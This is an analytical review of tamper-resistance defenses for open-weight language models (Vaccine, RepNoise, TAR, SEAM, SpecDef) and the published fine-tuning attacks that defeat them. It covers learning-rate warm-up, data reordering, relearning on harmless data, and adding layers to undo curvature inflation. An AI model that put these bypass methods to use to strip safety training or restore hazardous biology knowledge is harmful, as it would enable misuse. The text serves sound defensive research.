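Premise 4 requires a model that is both harmful and useful, and published attacks do not always produce one. Zloczower and colleagues defended Llama-2-7B-chat with Vaccine, which trains a model to keep refusing while its internal activations are perturbed, and then attacked it. At their highest learning rate, the model's harmfulness score rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its accuracy on general questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. The run is direct evidence for premise 4, for that model and at that level of harm.

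The results differ for VAA, a defense that trains refusals under small changes to the weights. On Qwen3-8B, the attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.363 at its peak, but by the end accuracy had dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the level expected from guessing on a four-choice test. On Zephyr-7B, harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, though the defense had already lowered the model's accuracy from 66.4% to 42.5% before the attack. Still, these runs don't show that an attacker can get a model that is both harmful and useful.

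The lack of a known break does not show that a defense is secure, because few people may have tried to break it. Casper and colleagues describe research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

Premise 4, like the definition of tamper resistance, has to mention a budget. Without one, the whole argument is open to the obvious objection that all security is relative to a budget. A burglar with enough time can open any safe, and someone with enough computers can guess any encryption key. If "does not bind the attacker" meant only that a defense would fail against unlimited resources, it would be true of every lock and no reason to avoid using one.

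Each extra bit in an encryption key doubles the work of trying every key, and cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts in the main ciphers, so a key's length gives a fair idea of how much computation an attack would take. Developers of tamper-resistant models lack a comparable measure and usually estimate the computation by running an attack and counting the steps. A successful attack gives only an upper bound, because a better procedure might need fewer steps, whereas a certificate of robustness would have to give a lower bound.

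Rosati and colleagues meet the same difficulty in their theory. They prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent recovers a capability within a calculable number of steps. They point out that certifying resistance would instead require proving a limit on the attacker's progress along every path the attack may take.

Athalye and colleagues also rejected artificially low limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand iterations. They wrote that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. That is right for attacks that take seconds, but not at every price. Raising the cost of an attack from $30 to $300 will deter hardly anyone who wants a weapon, but raising it from $300,000 to $3 million would put the attack out of reach for most people, unless they could get an equally harmful model more cheaply elsewhere.

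## How current defenses model the attacker, and what happened when training changed

A developer who trains a model to resist tampering has to include some version of the attacker in the training objective, because the real attack comes later. Zloczower and colleagues sorted the fifteen defenses in their survey, twelve of which date from 2025 or later, by how they model the attacker. The defenses' mechanisms vary a great deal, but their objectives take only four basic forms, which the researchers call loss templates.

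They also sorted the defenses by aim. An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defense can try to prevent either. Twelve are anchoring defenses, which try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The other three are self-destruction defenses, which allow the attacker's training but try to make it ruin the model's general abilities.

The templates share some notation. The harmful loss L_h is the model's loss on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfill them, and the attacker wants to lower it. The safety loss L_s is the loss on refusals, and the capability loss L_c is the loss on ordinary tasks. A developer with no thought of tampering would minimize

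L_align = L_s + L_c

Every defense in the survey keeps L_c, because the model would be useless without it. The templates differ in the term they add for the attacker.

### Robust basins

In this template, the developer trains the model to behave well even when something disturbs it:

minimize over θ: [ max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) ] + λ L_c(θ)

Here δ is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances the developer considers, and λ sets the importance of capability. The developer finds the δ that does the most damage, then trains the model to keep refusing despite it. If this works, the released weights sit in a basin, a region where the loss stays low in every direction.

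Vaccine applies the idea to activations instead of weights. According to *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a later variant, each Vaccine training step takes two passes through the model. In the first, the developer computes the gradient on safety examples and uses it to find the worst disturbance for every layer, up to a fixed size. In the second, the developer adds those disturbances and computes the update. Storing them for all layers takes a lot of memory, so Targeted Vaccine disturbs only some layers.

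Suppose a model complies with a harmful request only if one activation is below zero, and each step of harmful fine-tuning lowers this activation by 0.05. After ordinary safety training the activation might be 0.1, and the attacker's third step makes it negative. A developer who trains the model to refuse despite any shift of up to 1 has to push the activation above 1, say to 1.2. The attacker now needs 25 steps, but can still succeed because fine-tuning can shift the activation by more than the developer trained against.

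*Vaccine* (2024) presents its method as protection for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. Such a company can keep a customer's training run short enough for the defense to hold, but once the weights are openly released, the attacker decides how long to train.

### Purged representations

The second template targets what the model computes internally when it reads harmful text:

minimize over θ: L_align(θ) − β L_h(θ) + α R_purge(θ; D_h)

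The minus sign means that the developer raises the harmful loss directly. D_h is a set of harmful examples, α and β are weights the developer picks, and R_purge penalizes any useful structure in the model's activations on those examples. RepNoise, the method from *Representation Noising*, penalizes the distance between these activations and random noise at each layer. It measures this distance with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples and is close to zero when both could have come from the same distribution.

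An example with a single weight shows why noise should hinder an attacker. Suppose the last layer of a model outputs w × h, where h is an activation, w starts at 0, and the attacker wants the output to be 1. With the loss (w × h − 1)²/2, the gradient for w is (w × h − 1) × h, which equals −h at w = 0. If h is 1 for every harmful example, every gradient is −1 and training raises w. If h is 1 for half of the examples and −1 for the other half, the gradients cancel and w stays at 0.

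In a full model, however, earlier layers compute h, and the attacker can train them too. Once those layers' weights change, the activations on harmful text are no longer the ones the developer scrambled. RepNoise protects the representations the model has at release, and the developer cannot scramble the new ones afterward.

### Simulated attacks

A developer can also run an attack during training and penalize the result:

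minimize over θ: L_align(θ) + λ R(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h)

θ′ is the model after the simulated attack, and R scores it. Booster simulates one harmful gradient step and penalizes any drop in the harmful loss. CTRAP also simulates one step, but it trains the resulting model to output a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue, so that harmful training will break it. The same template can therefore serve either strategy, depending on what the developer wants θ′ to be.

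TAR, the method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards*, looks much further ahead, to K = 64 simulated steps. Tamirisa and colleagues begin with an unlearning method called Random Mapping, which pushes the activations for each token of hazardous text towards a random vector assigned to that token. They then train the model with

minimize over θ: λ_TR × (average over simulated attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

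L_retain keeps the model's predictions good on ordinary text and its activations close to what they were before this stage. For hazardous knowledge, L_TR is the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so minimizing L_TR pushes the attacked model towards giving every token the same probability. Llama-3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so the maximum entropy is ln(128,256), or about 11.76.

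When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's own loss, it exploded in the first few simulated steps but was soon low again. When they used entropy instead, the attacker's loss ended up high throughout the simulated run.

To update θ, the developer needs to know how the loss after the attack depends on the weights before it. Tracing this back through 64 steps of training would take far too much computation, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as if it added a fixed change to the weights. They compute the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones. They also use points along one 64-step run as separate simulated attacks.

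The weak point here is the horizon K. Take the one-weight model with loss ½(a − 1)² and an attacker who uses a learning rate of 0.1 and needs a loss of 0.01 or less. A developer who simulates K = 8 steps, and requires only that the loss be above 0.01 afterward, could release the model with a = 0.67. The loss is 0.0101 after 8 steps and 0.0082 after 9, so the attacker succeeds one step after the simulation ends.

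TAR did considerably better than this toy. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model for 1,000 steps, more than 15 times the number simulated in its training, and the attacker's loss never came down from its plateau. But resistance still depended on how many steps the developer simulated. When they trained versions with K set to 8, 16, 32 and 64, the plateau lasted longer as K increased.

### Coupled losses

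The last template has no simulated attacker. The developer adds a term that ties harmful improvement to a loss of capability:

minimize over θ: L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)

D_c is a set of ordinary tasks. SEAM, as Zloczower and colleagues describe it, uses the gradients of the two losses, g_h for harmful examples and g_c for ordinary ones, and makes their cosine similarity as small as possible:

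L_couple = (g_h · g_c) / (|g_h| |g_c|)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small step against g_h, with learning rate η, changes the capability loss by about −η (g_h · g_c). When the cosine is negative, the capability loss rises, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it becomes more harmful.

SDD aims for the same result through its training data. The developer trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent, helpful text about something else. An attacker has to undo that behavior, and the developer hopes this will damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

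SEAM's protection depends on the gradient of the harmful-task loss, g_h, opposing the gradient of the capability loss, g_c, at the released weights. Suppose g_h = (1, 0.5) and g_c = (−1, 0.5), which gives a cosine of −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step against g_h changes the weights by (−0.1, −0.05) and raises the capability loss by about 0.075. An attacker who trains on harmful and ordinary examples together instead steps against the sum of the gradients, (0, 1), which lowers both losses by about 0.05. Some direction always lowers both losses unless the gradients are exactly opposed. Even then, the opposition holds only at the released weights, because both gradients change with every update.

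That arithmetic doesn't show that SEAM fails in practice. In a model with billions of weights, the shared direction may be hard to follow for long. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss, so it doesn't depend on the trap alone. Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM.

### What TAR withstood

Of these methods, TAR had by far the broadest published test. While training the biology version, Tamirisa and colleagues simulated six similar attacks, which combined three choices of text with two learning rates. All six used AdamW, updated every weight, and ran for 64 steps at a constant learning rate.

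The 26 test attacks ran for 500 steps and were more varied. They included three other optimizers, a learning rate ten times lower than any in training, rates that rose gradually or cycled up and down, smaller and larger batches, a collection of biology text that the developers had held back, and LoRA. But 20 of the 26 trained on the same collection of biology text.

Averaged over all 26 tests, accuracy on WMDP-Bio with TAR rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%. The undefended model scored 70.5%, and four other unlearning methods ended between 61.3% and 66.0%. The simulated attacks seem to explain TAR's resistance, because accuracy with Random Mapping alone rose from 27.3% to 61.6% under the same tests. TAR also held up in chemistry, where accuracy fell from 28.4% to 27.1%, and in cybersecurity, where it rose from 23.6% to 28.6%.

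Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and against some learning rates not used in its training. An average across attacks can hide such failures, which matters because an attacker needs only one procedure that works. In a hypothetical case where 24 attacks left the model at 32.3% and two restored it to 70%, the average would also be 35.2%.

Earlier versions of TAR had failed against an attack that trained on harmless and hazardous text in turn. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of that attack to the simulated attacks, and accuracy under the full attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This is evidence, as they argue, that a developer can patch specific weaknesses. But the developer has to find each weakness before release, since they also note that nobody can "unrelease" a model.

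The TAR version meant to preserve refusals had much weaker results. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, the TAR version was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary model, with success rates of 31.4% and 14.7%, respectively.

### Small changes to the published attacks

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the RepNoise and TAR models released by their developers, staying mostly within the limits each model's paper had set for the attacker. The RepNoise paper had reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. For TAR, Qi and colleagues tested the biology version.

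Qi and colleagues first changed only the order of the training examples. The RepNoise code had always presented them in the same order, so each attack had only one possible outcome. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs was about as harmful as an attack on the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also repeated three attacks on TAR. The original paper had reported two of these as failures and one as a partial success at about 45%. Each passed 60% on WMDP-Bio in at least one of five runs.

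Tamirisa and colleagues later traced part of this to a software fault. A data-loading tool had ignored the random seeds they set, so their tests used only data orders that the model had already faced in training. With the fault corrected, TAR's plateau held for 500 steps regardless of data order and varied from run to run after that. Qi and colleagues quote the original paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps, while the current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

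Next they replaced the developers' training code with the trainer from Hugging Face, whose software most people in the field use. The settings stayed the same, but the two programs differ in small ways, such as which tokens count towards the loss. The attacks became more consistent on both models, and RepNoise became as vulnerable as the model with no defense.

The learning rate schedule mattered even more for TAR, and its effect suggests how the defense works. In some failed attacks, Qi and colleagues saw enormous gradients in the first few steps and a sudden jump in the loss. They suspect that the resulting updates were large enough to break the model. The one-weight model with loss ½(a − 1)² diverges in a similar way at a learning rate of 2.1, where each step overshoots by more than the last. Many people who fine-tune models use a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from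 near zero. Tamirisa and colleagues had tested a short one. With a longer warm-up, followed by a gradual decline in the learning rate, the loss fell smoothly and the attack consistently restored most of the lost accuracy.

All six of TAR's simulated attacks in biology started at full learning rate. A model can do well against such attacks by making the first training steps unstable, and the objective does not require more. This plausibly explains why TAR generalized to many test attacks but failed against a common training technique, though Qi and colleagues did not prove it.

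One change involved no training. The usual WMDP test gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama-3's chat format and read the answers from the text the model wrote, the first published TAR model's score rose from about 25% to more than 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to the ordinary text they had used to preserve the model's abilities, which contained a good deal of the material they wanted it to forget. They cleaned the data and trained a second model, which did not have this weakness.

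The second model often produced garbled text when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" TAR lowered its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 74.4% to 4.8%, and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 54.7% to 21.1%. Its score on MMLU, the test Tamirisa and colleagues had used to measure the defense's side effects, dropped by only about 11 points. MMLU is multiple-choice, so a model can do fairly well on it while being unable to write a coherent paragraph. TAR also made the model comply more often with harmful requests outside biology. On one set of these requests, the rate rose from 22.2% to 32.2%.

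The last change was to the content of the training data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the second TAR model on the harmless biology text that its developers had wanted it to remember, and its accuracy on the hazardous questions largely came back. In the conference version of the paper, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that a model defended with RepNoise regained much of its tendency to answer harmful questions after training on 100 harmless examples. The harmless data couldn't have taught the missing knowledge, so the defenses must have suppressed most of the capability rather than removed it.

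Qi and colleagues say that TAR did make some attacks harder and that defenses like it may require more effort from an attacker in some cases. They object to claims that go beyond the attacks a paper has tested, and they compare evaluating defenses to rating safes. A TL-15 safe is certified to withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. The certification doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools.

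### Longer training with the same attack

Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of longer training while keeping the data, objective and optimizer the same. They applied six defenses (Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning, which trains an unlearning objective to withstand small changes to the weights) to each of four models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They then fine-tuned every defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful questions and answers for three passes through the data (3,375 steps). They repeated this at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and measured harmfulness and capability at 21 points in each run.

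Harmfulness rose in all 72 cases, but that count includes a rise of only 0.022 on the StrongREJECT scale, which hardly matters. The average rise of 0.372 is more informative, and the largest was 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528, so it made practically no difference whether the developer had used a defense, or which one.

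The defenses often failed early. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so an attacker would not have needed to train for unusually long.

VAA on Zephyr was the only defense that kept harmfulness low throughout. The defense had already weakened the model before release, and the attack lowered capability further, to 37.8% at the highest learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether VAA would hold for longer than three passes.

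In other runs the attacker got a harmful model but lost capability, which is the outcome self-destruction defenses are designed to produce. The loss was modest with CTRAP, a defense of this kind. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, the model's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell from 57.4% to 50.1%, a trade an attacker would probably accept. VAA is an anchoring defense, yet it caused a larger loss on Qwen3, where capability dropped by 20 points. A defense's effect under attack can be quite different from the one its designers planned.

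The study has gaps that matter for the templates. It includes no defense that purges representations, and it leaves out SEAM and TAR. Each run used a single random seed. SAM-unlearning was designed to remove hazardous biology knowledge, and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to refusals, so its results here are weak evidence of how well it removes that knowledge. Vaccine was not designed for open release.

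The attack also trained only on harmful answers, with no ordinary text to help the model keep its other abilities. An attacker who cared about capability would probably add some, so the runs that ended in a damaged model may make those defenses look better than they are.

### A sweep of learning rates

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues varied only the learning rate. They fine-tuned models protected by ten earlier defenses against relearning hazardous biology, using up to five learning rates with three random seeds each, and counted the steps until accuracy on WMDP-Bio passed 60%. The table gives the average count for three of the defenses and for an undefended model, with learning rates shown as multiples of the smallest.

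| Model | Accuracy before training | Smallest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | not in 510 | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | not in 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the smallest rate, TAR was still at 30.7% after 510 steps, barely above where it started. The attack was effective at this rate, since the undefended model passed 60% in 93 steps. RMU and RepNoise also stayed below 60% through step 510, but they were closer to it, at 55.8% and 46.8%. A paper that reported only the results at this rate could have called TAR robust with some justification.

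With a rate ten times larger, the same defense lasted about 66 steps. That is 46 steps more than the undefended model and over three times as long, so TAR did slow the attacker down at every rate. But Casper and colleagues put the cost of thousands of fine-tuning steps at tens of dollars, so 46 more steps would add almost nothing to the attacker's expenses.

The largest learning rate in the sweep lies between the two that Tamirisa and colleagues simulated while training TAR. TAR lasted about 66 steps at that rate too, barely more than the 64 it was trained against, although in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests it held for 500 steps at both neighboring rates. The learning rate alone therefore can't explain the difference. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used Llama-3.1 rather than Llama-3, and their undefended model started at 48.2% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 70.5% for Tamirisa and colleagues'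 model, which suggests that the tests differed too. Comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons between the two papers.

The other defenses also depend on the attacker's choice of learning rate. Seven of the nine that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tried at the smallest rate got through 510 steps without passing 60%. At the largest rate, all ten failed, the longest-lasting after an average of 126 steps. In the same sweep, the researchers' own method, SpecDef, which raises the curvature of the loss, made training break down at every rate.

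## Curvature, learning rates and a change of coordinates

SpecDef works by exploiting the limit that curvature puts on the learning rate. A model with two weights, u and v, shows how that limit arises. Suppose the loss is

½(10⁶u² + (v − 1)²)

and training starts at u = 1 and v = 0. The best values are u = 0 and v = 1. The curvature is 10⁶ along u and 1 along v, so the slope changes a million times faster when u moves than when v does. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u by (1 − 10⁶η) and multiplies the distance between v and 1 by (1 − η).

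With η = 3 × 10⁻⁶, each step multiplies u by −2, so the weight overshoots zero and doubles its distance from it. After 20 steps it is more than a million from zero. Every rate above 2 × 10⁻⁶ diverges, and at exactly 2 × 10⁻⁶ the weight flips between 1 and −1. The attacker therefore has to stay below 2 × 10⁻⁶, and even just below that limit a step removes only about two millionths of the error in v. Cutting that error tenfold takes about ln(10) / (2 × 10⁻⁶), or 1.15 million steps.

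Now suppose the attacker measures u in different units and trains u′ = 1000u instead. The loss becomes

½(u′² + (v − 1)²)

and the curvature is 1 in both directions. Training starts at u′ = 1000 and v = 0, and one step with a learning rate of 1 lands on u′ = 0 and v = 1, which is the exact solution. Every pair (u, v) still has a matching pair (u′, v) with the same loss, so the attacker has changed only the description of the model.

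Training is slow because of the ratio between the two curvatures, since a single learning rate has to suit both weights. High curvature alone does not slow it. If the curvature were 10⁶ along both weights, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would also finish in one step.

### Bounds on the number of steps

For losses more complicated than this one, optimization theory uses the smoothness constant L, the most that the gradient can change per unit of movement in the weights. In the example L is 10⁶. L is always at least as large as the curvature in the sharpest direction, and 1/L is a safe learning rate for gradient descent. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues start from two standard results, in which d is the distance from the starting weights to a solution:

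gradient descent: (L × d / ε)² steps are enough to shrink the gradient to length ε

Nesterov's method: √(2 × L × d² / ε) − 1 steps are enough to bring the loss within ε of its minimum

Nesterov's method is gradient descent with a form of momentum. The second result assumes a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl. No method that uses only gradients has a fundamentally better guarantee for all such losses. Both counts grow with L, and if a developer makes L a million times larger, the count for Nesterov's method grows a thousandfold.

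These formulas give a sufficient number of steps, but fewer may be enough. In the two-weight example, the loss is 0.005 when u is 0 and the error in v is 0.1. Nesterov's formula gives about 28,000 steps to reach that loss from the original starting point. After the change of units, L is 1 but the starting point is about 1,000 away from the solution, so the formula still gives about 20,000 steps, although gradient descent can reach the solution in one. A large L therefore removes a guarantee of fast training but doesn't prove that training must be slow. The limit on stable learning rates is firmer, and SpecDef depends on it.

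The formulas suggest that increasing d would also slow an attacker. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues doubt that this can work, because pretrained weights already lie close to good weights for most tasks, and methods that try to move them away by raising the harmful loss have done badly. This reasoning fits suppressed capabilities better than removed ones, because a model never trained on the relevant material may start much further from good weights.

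### How SpecDef raises curvature

Any matrix rotates its input, stretches it by different amounts along different directions, and rotates it again. The stretch factors are the matrix's singular values. SpecDef multiplies some of them by a large number and adds a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor, so the model's outputs don't change.

If a layer only multiplies its input by 2, SpecDef could replace the 2 with 2,000 and add a new layer that multiplies by 0.001. The two layers together still multiply by 2. But if a training step moves the 0.001 by 0.0001, the output for an input of 1 changes by 0.2. The same step on the original 2 would have changed the output by 0.0001. For a squared loss, the curvature along the new weight is 2,000², or 4 million, times the curvature along the original weight.

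An attacker could still train the new weight quickly with a tiny learning rate, but the rest of the network would barely move, like v in the earlier example. AdamW has a similar problem because it tends to move every weight by a similar amount, which is far too much for the new one.

In a deep network, the inflated matrix also raises the curvature that other layers experience. Suppose a chain of three layers computes w₃ × w₂ × w₁ × x. The effect on the output of changing w₁ depends on w₃, and the second derivative that measures this dependence is w₂ × x. Making w₂ a thousand times larger makes that entry a thousand times larger too. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove a general version for the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss:

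largest curvature ≥ (largest stretch of a chosen matrix) × (terms from neighboring layers) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

The two cosines measure how well the stretched directions line up with the directions the neighboring layers use. If either pair is at right angles, its cosine is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. To make good alignment more likely, the researchers usually inflated the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers.

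If any learning rate, however small, still made progress, high curvature would only delay an attacker. In practice the learning rate has a floor, because computers store weights with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues report that many language models learn nothing once the learning rate drops below a certain value. SpecDef is meant to push the highest stable rate below that floor, which would leave the attacker with no rate that works. An attacker may be able to lower the floor by storing the weights more precisely, but this uses more memory.

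A developer can apply SpecDef without any training, and applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds. It uses only the weight matrices, whereas Nguyen and colleagues object that earlier defenses based on curvature do not scale because estimating the Hessian takes too much computation. Even when the multiplier was a billion, scores on four tests of general ability changed by at most one point.

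### SpecDef under attack

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology through an earlier method, ELM. They counted a run as diverged if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. Doubling is a clear loss of ability, though not always a total collapse.

Without SpecDef, relearning brought the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio above 60% at all five learning rates, in 120 steps or fewer on average. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged, typically within about ten steps, and average accuracy stayed near its starting value of 20%. LoRA attacks on gpt-oss-20b also diverged in every run at 10,000, but at 1,000 they still reached 67% on average at the lowest learning rate.

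A weak version of SpecDef can help the attacker. An undefended Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on harmful answers at the smallest learning rate, took 293 steps to reach 60% harmfulness. With a multiplier of 1,000, runs ended after an average of 33 steps at an average harmfulness of 67%, although at least one of the three runs had diverged. Larger singular values make gradients larger, which speeds up training as long as the steps remain stable. In this test, only a multiplier of 1 million made every run diverge at every learning rate. A multiplier that protects against one kind of harm may therefore be too low for another.

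The researchers also tested SpecDef on Stable Diffusion, an image generator from which an earlier method had erased nudity. The erased model still produced 59 instances of nudity, and fine-tuning raised the number to 311. With SpecDef, the count after fine-tuning was zero. Because this is lower than the count before any attack, it suggests that fine-tuning damaged the generator rather than merely failing to restore the erased content. A broken generator would also be useless to an attacker, but the result doesn't show that the model would have kept its other abilities.

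In principle, a better optimizer could get around high curvature. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature and solves the two-weight example in one step, in either set of units. But a model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical optimizers approximate it. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only its diagonal, the curvature along each weight separately. Muon instead evens out the size of each update across a matrix's directions.

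A diagonal is enough when the sharp direction coincides with one weight, as in the example. It is of no use for the loss

½(10⁶(u + v)² + (u − v − 1)²)

where the curvature along u and the curvature along v are the same. Dividing both slopes by the same number changes only the overall learning rate. The sharp direction here combines the two weights, and in a large network it may combine millions.

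The table gives, for each optimizer, the smallest multiplier in the tests at which every relearning run diverged at every learning rate.

| Optimizer | What it does | Smallest multiplier at which all runs diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | estimates the curvature along each weight | 1,000 |
| AdamW | scales each weight's step by its past gradients | 2,500 |
| AdaHessian | estimates the curvature along each weight, using random vectors | 10,000 |
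| Muon | evens out the update across a matrix's directions | 100,000 |

The researchers tried different multipliers and learning rates for each optimizer, so the thresholds are approximate. Muon did best against SpecDef. At a multiplier of 1,000, its fastest attack took 140 steps on average, compared with 316 with no defense. Even at 100,000, the diverged models scored between 33% and 40% on WMDP-Bio, well above where they had started, so the attack restored some of the knowledge even as it damaged the models.

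These optimizers easily overcame the earlier defenses that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues tested, but changing the optimizer alone was not enough against SpecDef at high settings. Two cruder measures, storing the weights at lower precision and scaling down the inflated layers, also failed because each immediately made the model numerically unstable.

### Undoing the defense with extra layers

The published form of SpecDef has an obvious weakness, which Rosati, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. The inflated matrix sits next to the layer that compensates for it, so an attacker can multiply the two and recover the original matrix. A developer might try to hide the compensation, but the researchers did not pursue this because their two theorems on the limits of this type of defense apply whether or not the compensation is hidden.

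Theorem 7 concerns changes to a network that raise its curvature as high as the developer likes while keeping its outputs the same or nearly the same. It assumes that the network alternates weight matrices with activation functions, which are fixed nonlinear steps. It also assumes that the inputs have bounded size, and that the activation functions and their first two derivatives approximately never increase the distance between two inputs. Under these assumptions, such a change must work by rewriting the weight matrices. The researchers extend the result to common modern architectures under further technical conditions.

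Theorem 8 bounds the number of layers an attacker needs to add to reverse it. For a network with n weight matrices whose largest singular value is M, an attacker can reduce that value to M^(1/k) by inserting at most (k − 1) × n linear layers, without changing the outputs. With k = 3, for example, a stretch of 1 million can become three successive stretches of 100. The attacker doesn't need to know how the developer raised the curvature.

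Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that any defense that works by prolonging harmful training is open to this attack. This conclusion is broader than their theorems and depends on their claim that curvature is the only workable way to prolong training, which they support with earlier research rather than a proof. Flattening the loss is an obvious alternative, and BECON, a defense by Nguyen and colleagues, combines plateaus with curvature. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues expect flat regions to be even easier to overcome, because an attacker can cross them with larger steps, and a higher learning rate did weaken BECON.

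Theorem 8 as stated limits the stretch of each matrix, but stretches in successive layers still multiply, so how far training recovers is partly a question for experiment. The researchers first defended a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B and attacked it with AdamW at a fixed learning rate. With one added layer, the attack recovered more than 60% accuracy against a multiplier of 100,000 but failed against 1 million. Two added layers were enough for 1 million, and three for 1 billion.

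The theorem matches this pattern well. In the three cases where the attacker added just enough layers for recovery, the multiplier per layer after splitting was about 316, 100 and 178. In every failed case it was 1,000 or more. The largest multiplier per layer that still allowed recovery was evidently somewhere between 316 and 1,000, so making the defense a thousand times stronger would force the attacker to add only about one more layer.

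An attacker must enlarge the model more when every layer is defended than when only one is, because moderate stretches in many layers compound. The experiment used SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model whose refusals an attacker can remove in ten steps of fine-tuning if it has no defense. SpecDef increased the model from 360 million to 876 million weights. To restore fast training, the attacker then had to enlarge the defended model by a factor of about 4 for a multiplier of 100,000, about 6 for 1 million and about 10 for 10 million.

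The last of these figures is uncertain. For the strongest setting, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also report 4.99 billion weights in total and 9.30 gigabytes of memory, up from 1.63, both about 5.7 times the earlier amounts. The time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If the attack still needed about ten steps, it would take a little over a minute.

The extra hardware needed for a model of that size deters nobody. Making a model with 70 billion weights six times larger would take hardware that few individuals own, which is a much greater obstacle. That obstacle exists only during training, since the attacker can multiply the added linear layers back together afterward, and only if the attacker cannot find the compensating layers and merge them before training.

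Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend this type of defense for the safety regime, where it faces no adversary, but not for the security regime. They write that even needing a substantial training budget would deter only attackers with few skills and resources, and would not stop a state that wants a weapon. For security they suggest different tools, such as hardware that verifies what software it is running.

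SpecDef has a serious drawback even in the safety setting, because it blocks training on any data. Someone fine-tuning the model on legal contracts faces the same divergence as someone training it to help with a weapon. Most people who would benefit from protection against accidents plan to fine-tune the model, so a defense that prevents this is not much use to them.

### Rescaling as a preconditioner

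The attacker who replaced u with 1000u had to change how the model computes its output. Many networks allow a similar change without altering the code, because some of their weights only appear multiplied together. In the earlier model that outputs a × b × x, the attacker wants the product ab to equal 1. If a developer releases it at a = 0 and b = 0.01, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 needs eight updates to bring the loss below 0.01. If the attacker first multiplies b by 100 and divides a by 100, the weights become a = 0 and b = 1. The output is still 0, but one update is now enough.

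The change makes the slope with respect to a 100 times larger, because that slope is proportional to b. Each unit of the rescaled a also equals 100 units of the original, so a moves 10,000 times as fast as before when measured in the original weights. By the same reasoning, b moves 10,000 times as slowly.

Rosati and colleagues prove the general rule. Let A be an invertible matrix, and suppose that replacing the weights θ with Aθ never changes the loss. Gradient descent on the rescaled weights, translated back into the original ones, follows

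new θ = θ − η × P × (gradient at θ), where P = A⁻¹(A⁻¹)ᵀ

P is a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before each step. In the example, it multiplies the slope for a by 10,000 and the slope for b by 1/10,000. A learning rate of 10,000 would have worked as well there because the slope for b starts at zero, but in a full network a rate that high would probably ruin other weights. Rescaling instead gives each group of weights its own rate.

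The rule holds at every step of plain gradient descent, but other optimizers need their own analysis. The attacker can use only the preconditioners that the network's structure makes possible. Rescaling weights that the attacker then freezes doesn't help if the loss depends on the remaining weights in the same way as before.

Language models have this structure in their attention layers, which compare two tokens by multiplying a list of numbers for one (its query) entry by entry with a list for the other (its key) and adding up the products. The query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) give 5. Doubling the query and halving the key gives (2, 4) and (1.5, 0.5), which also give 5. The attacker can rescale the matrices that produce all the queries and keys in the same way, by any nonzero factor.

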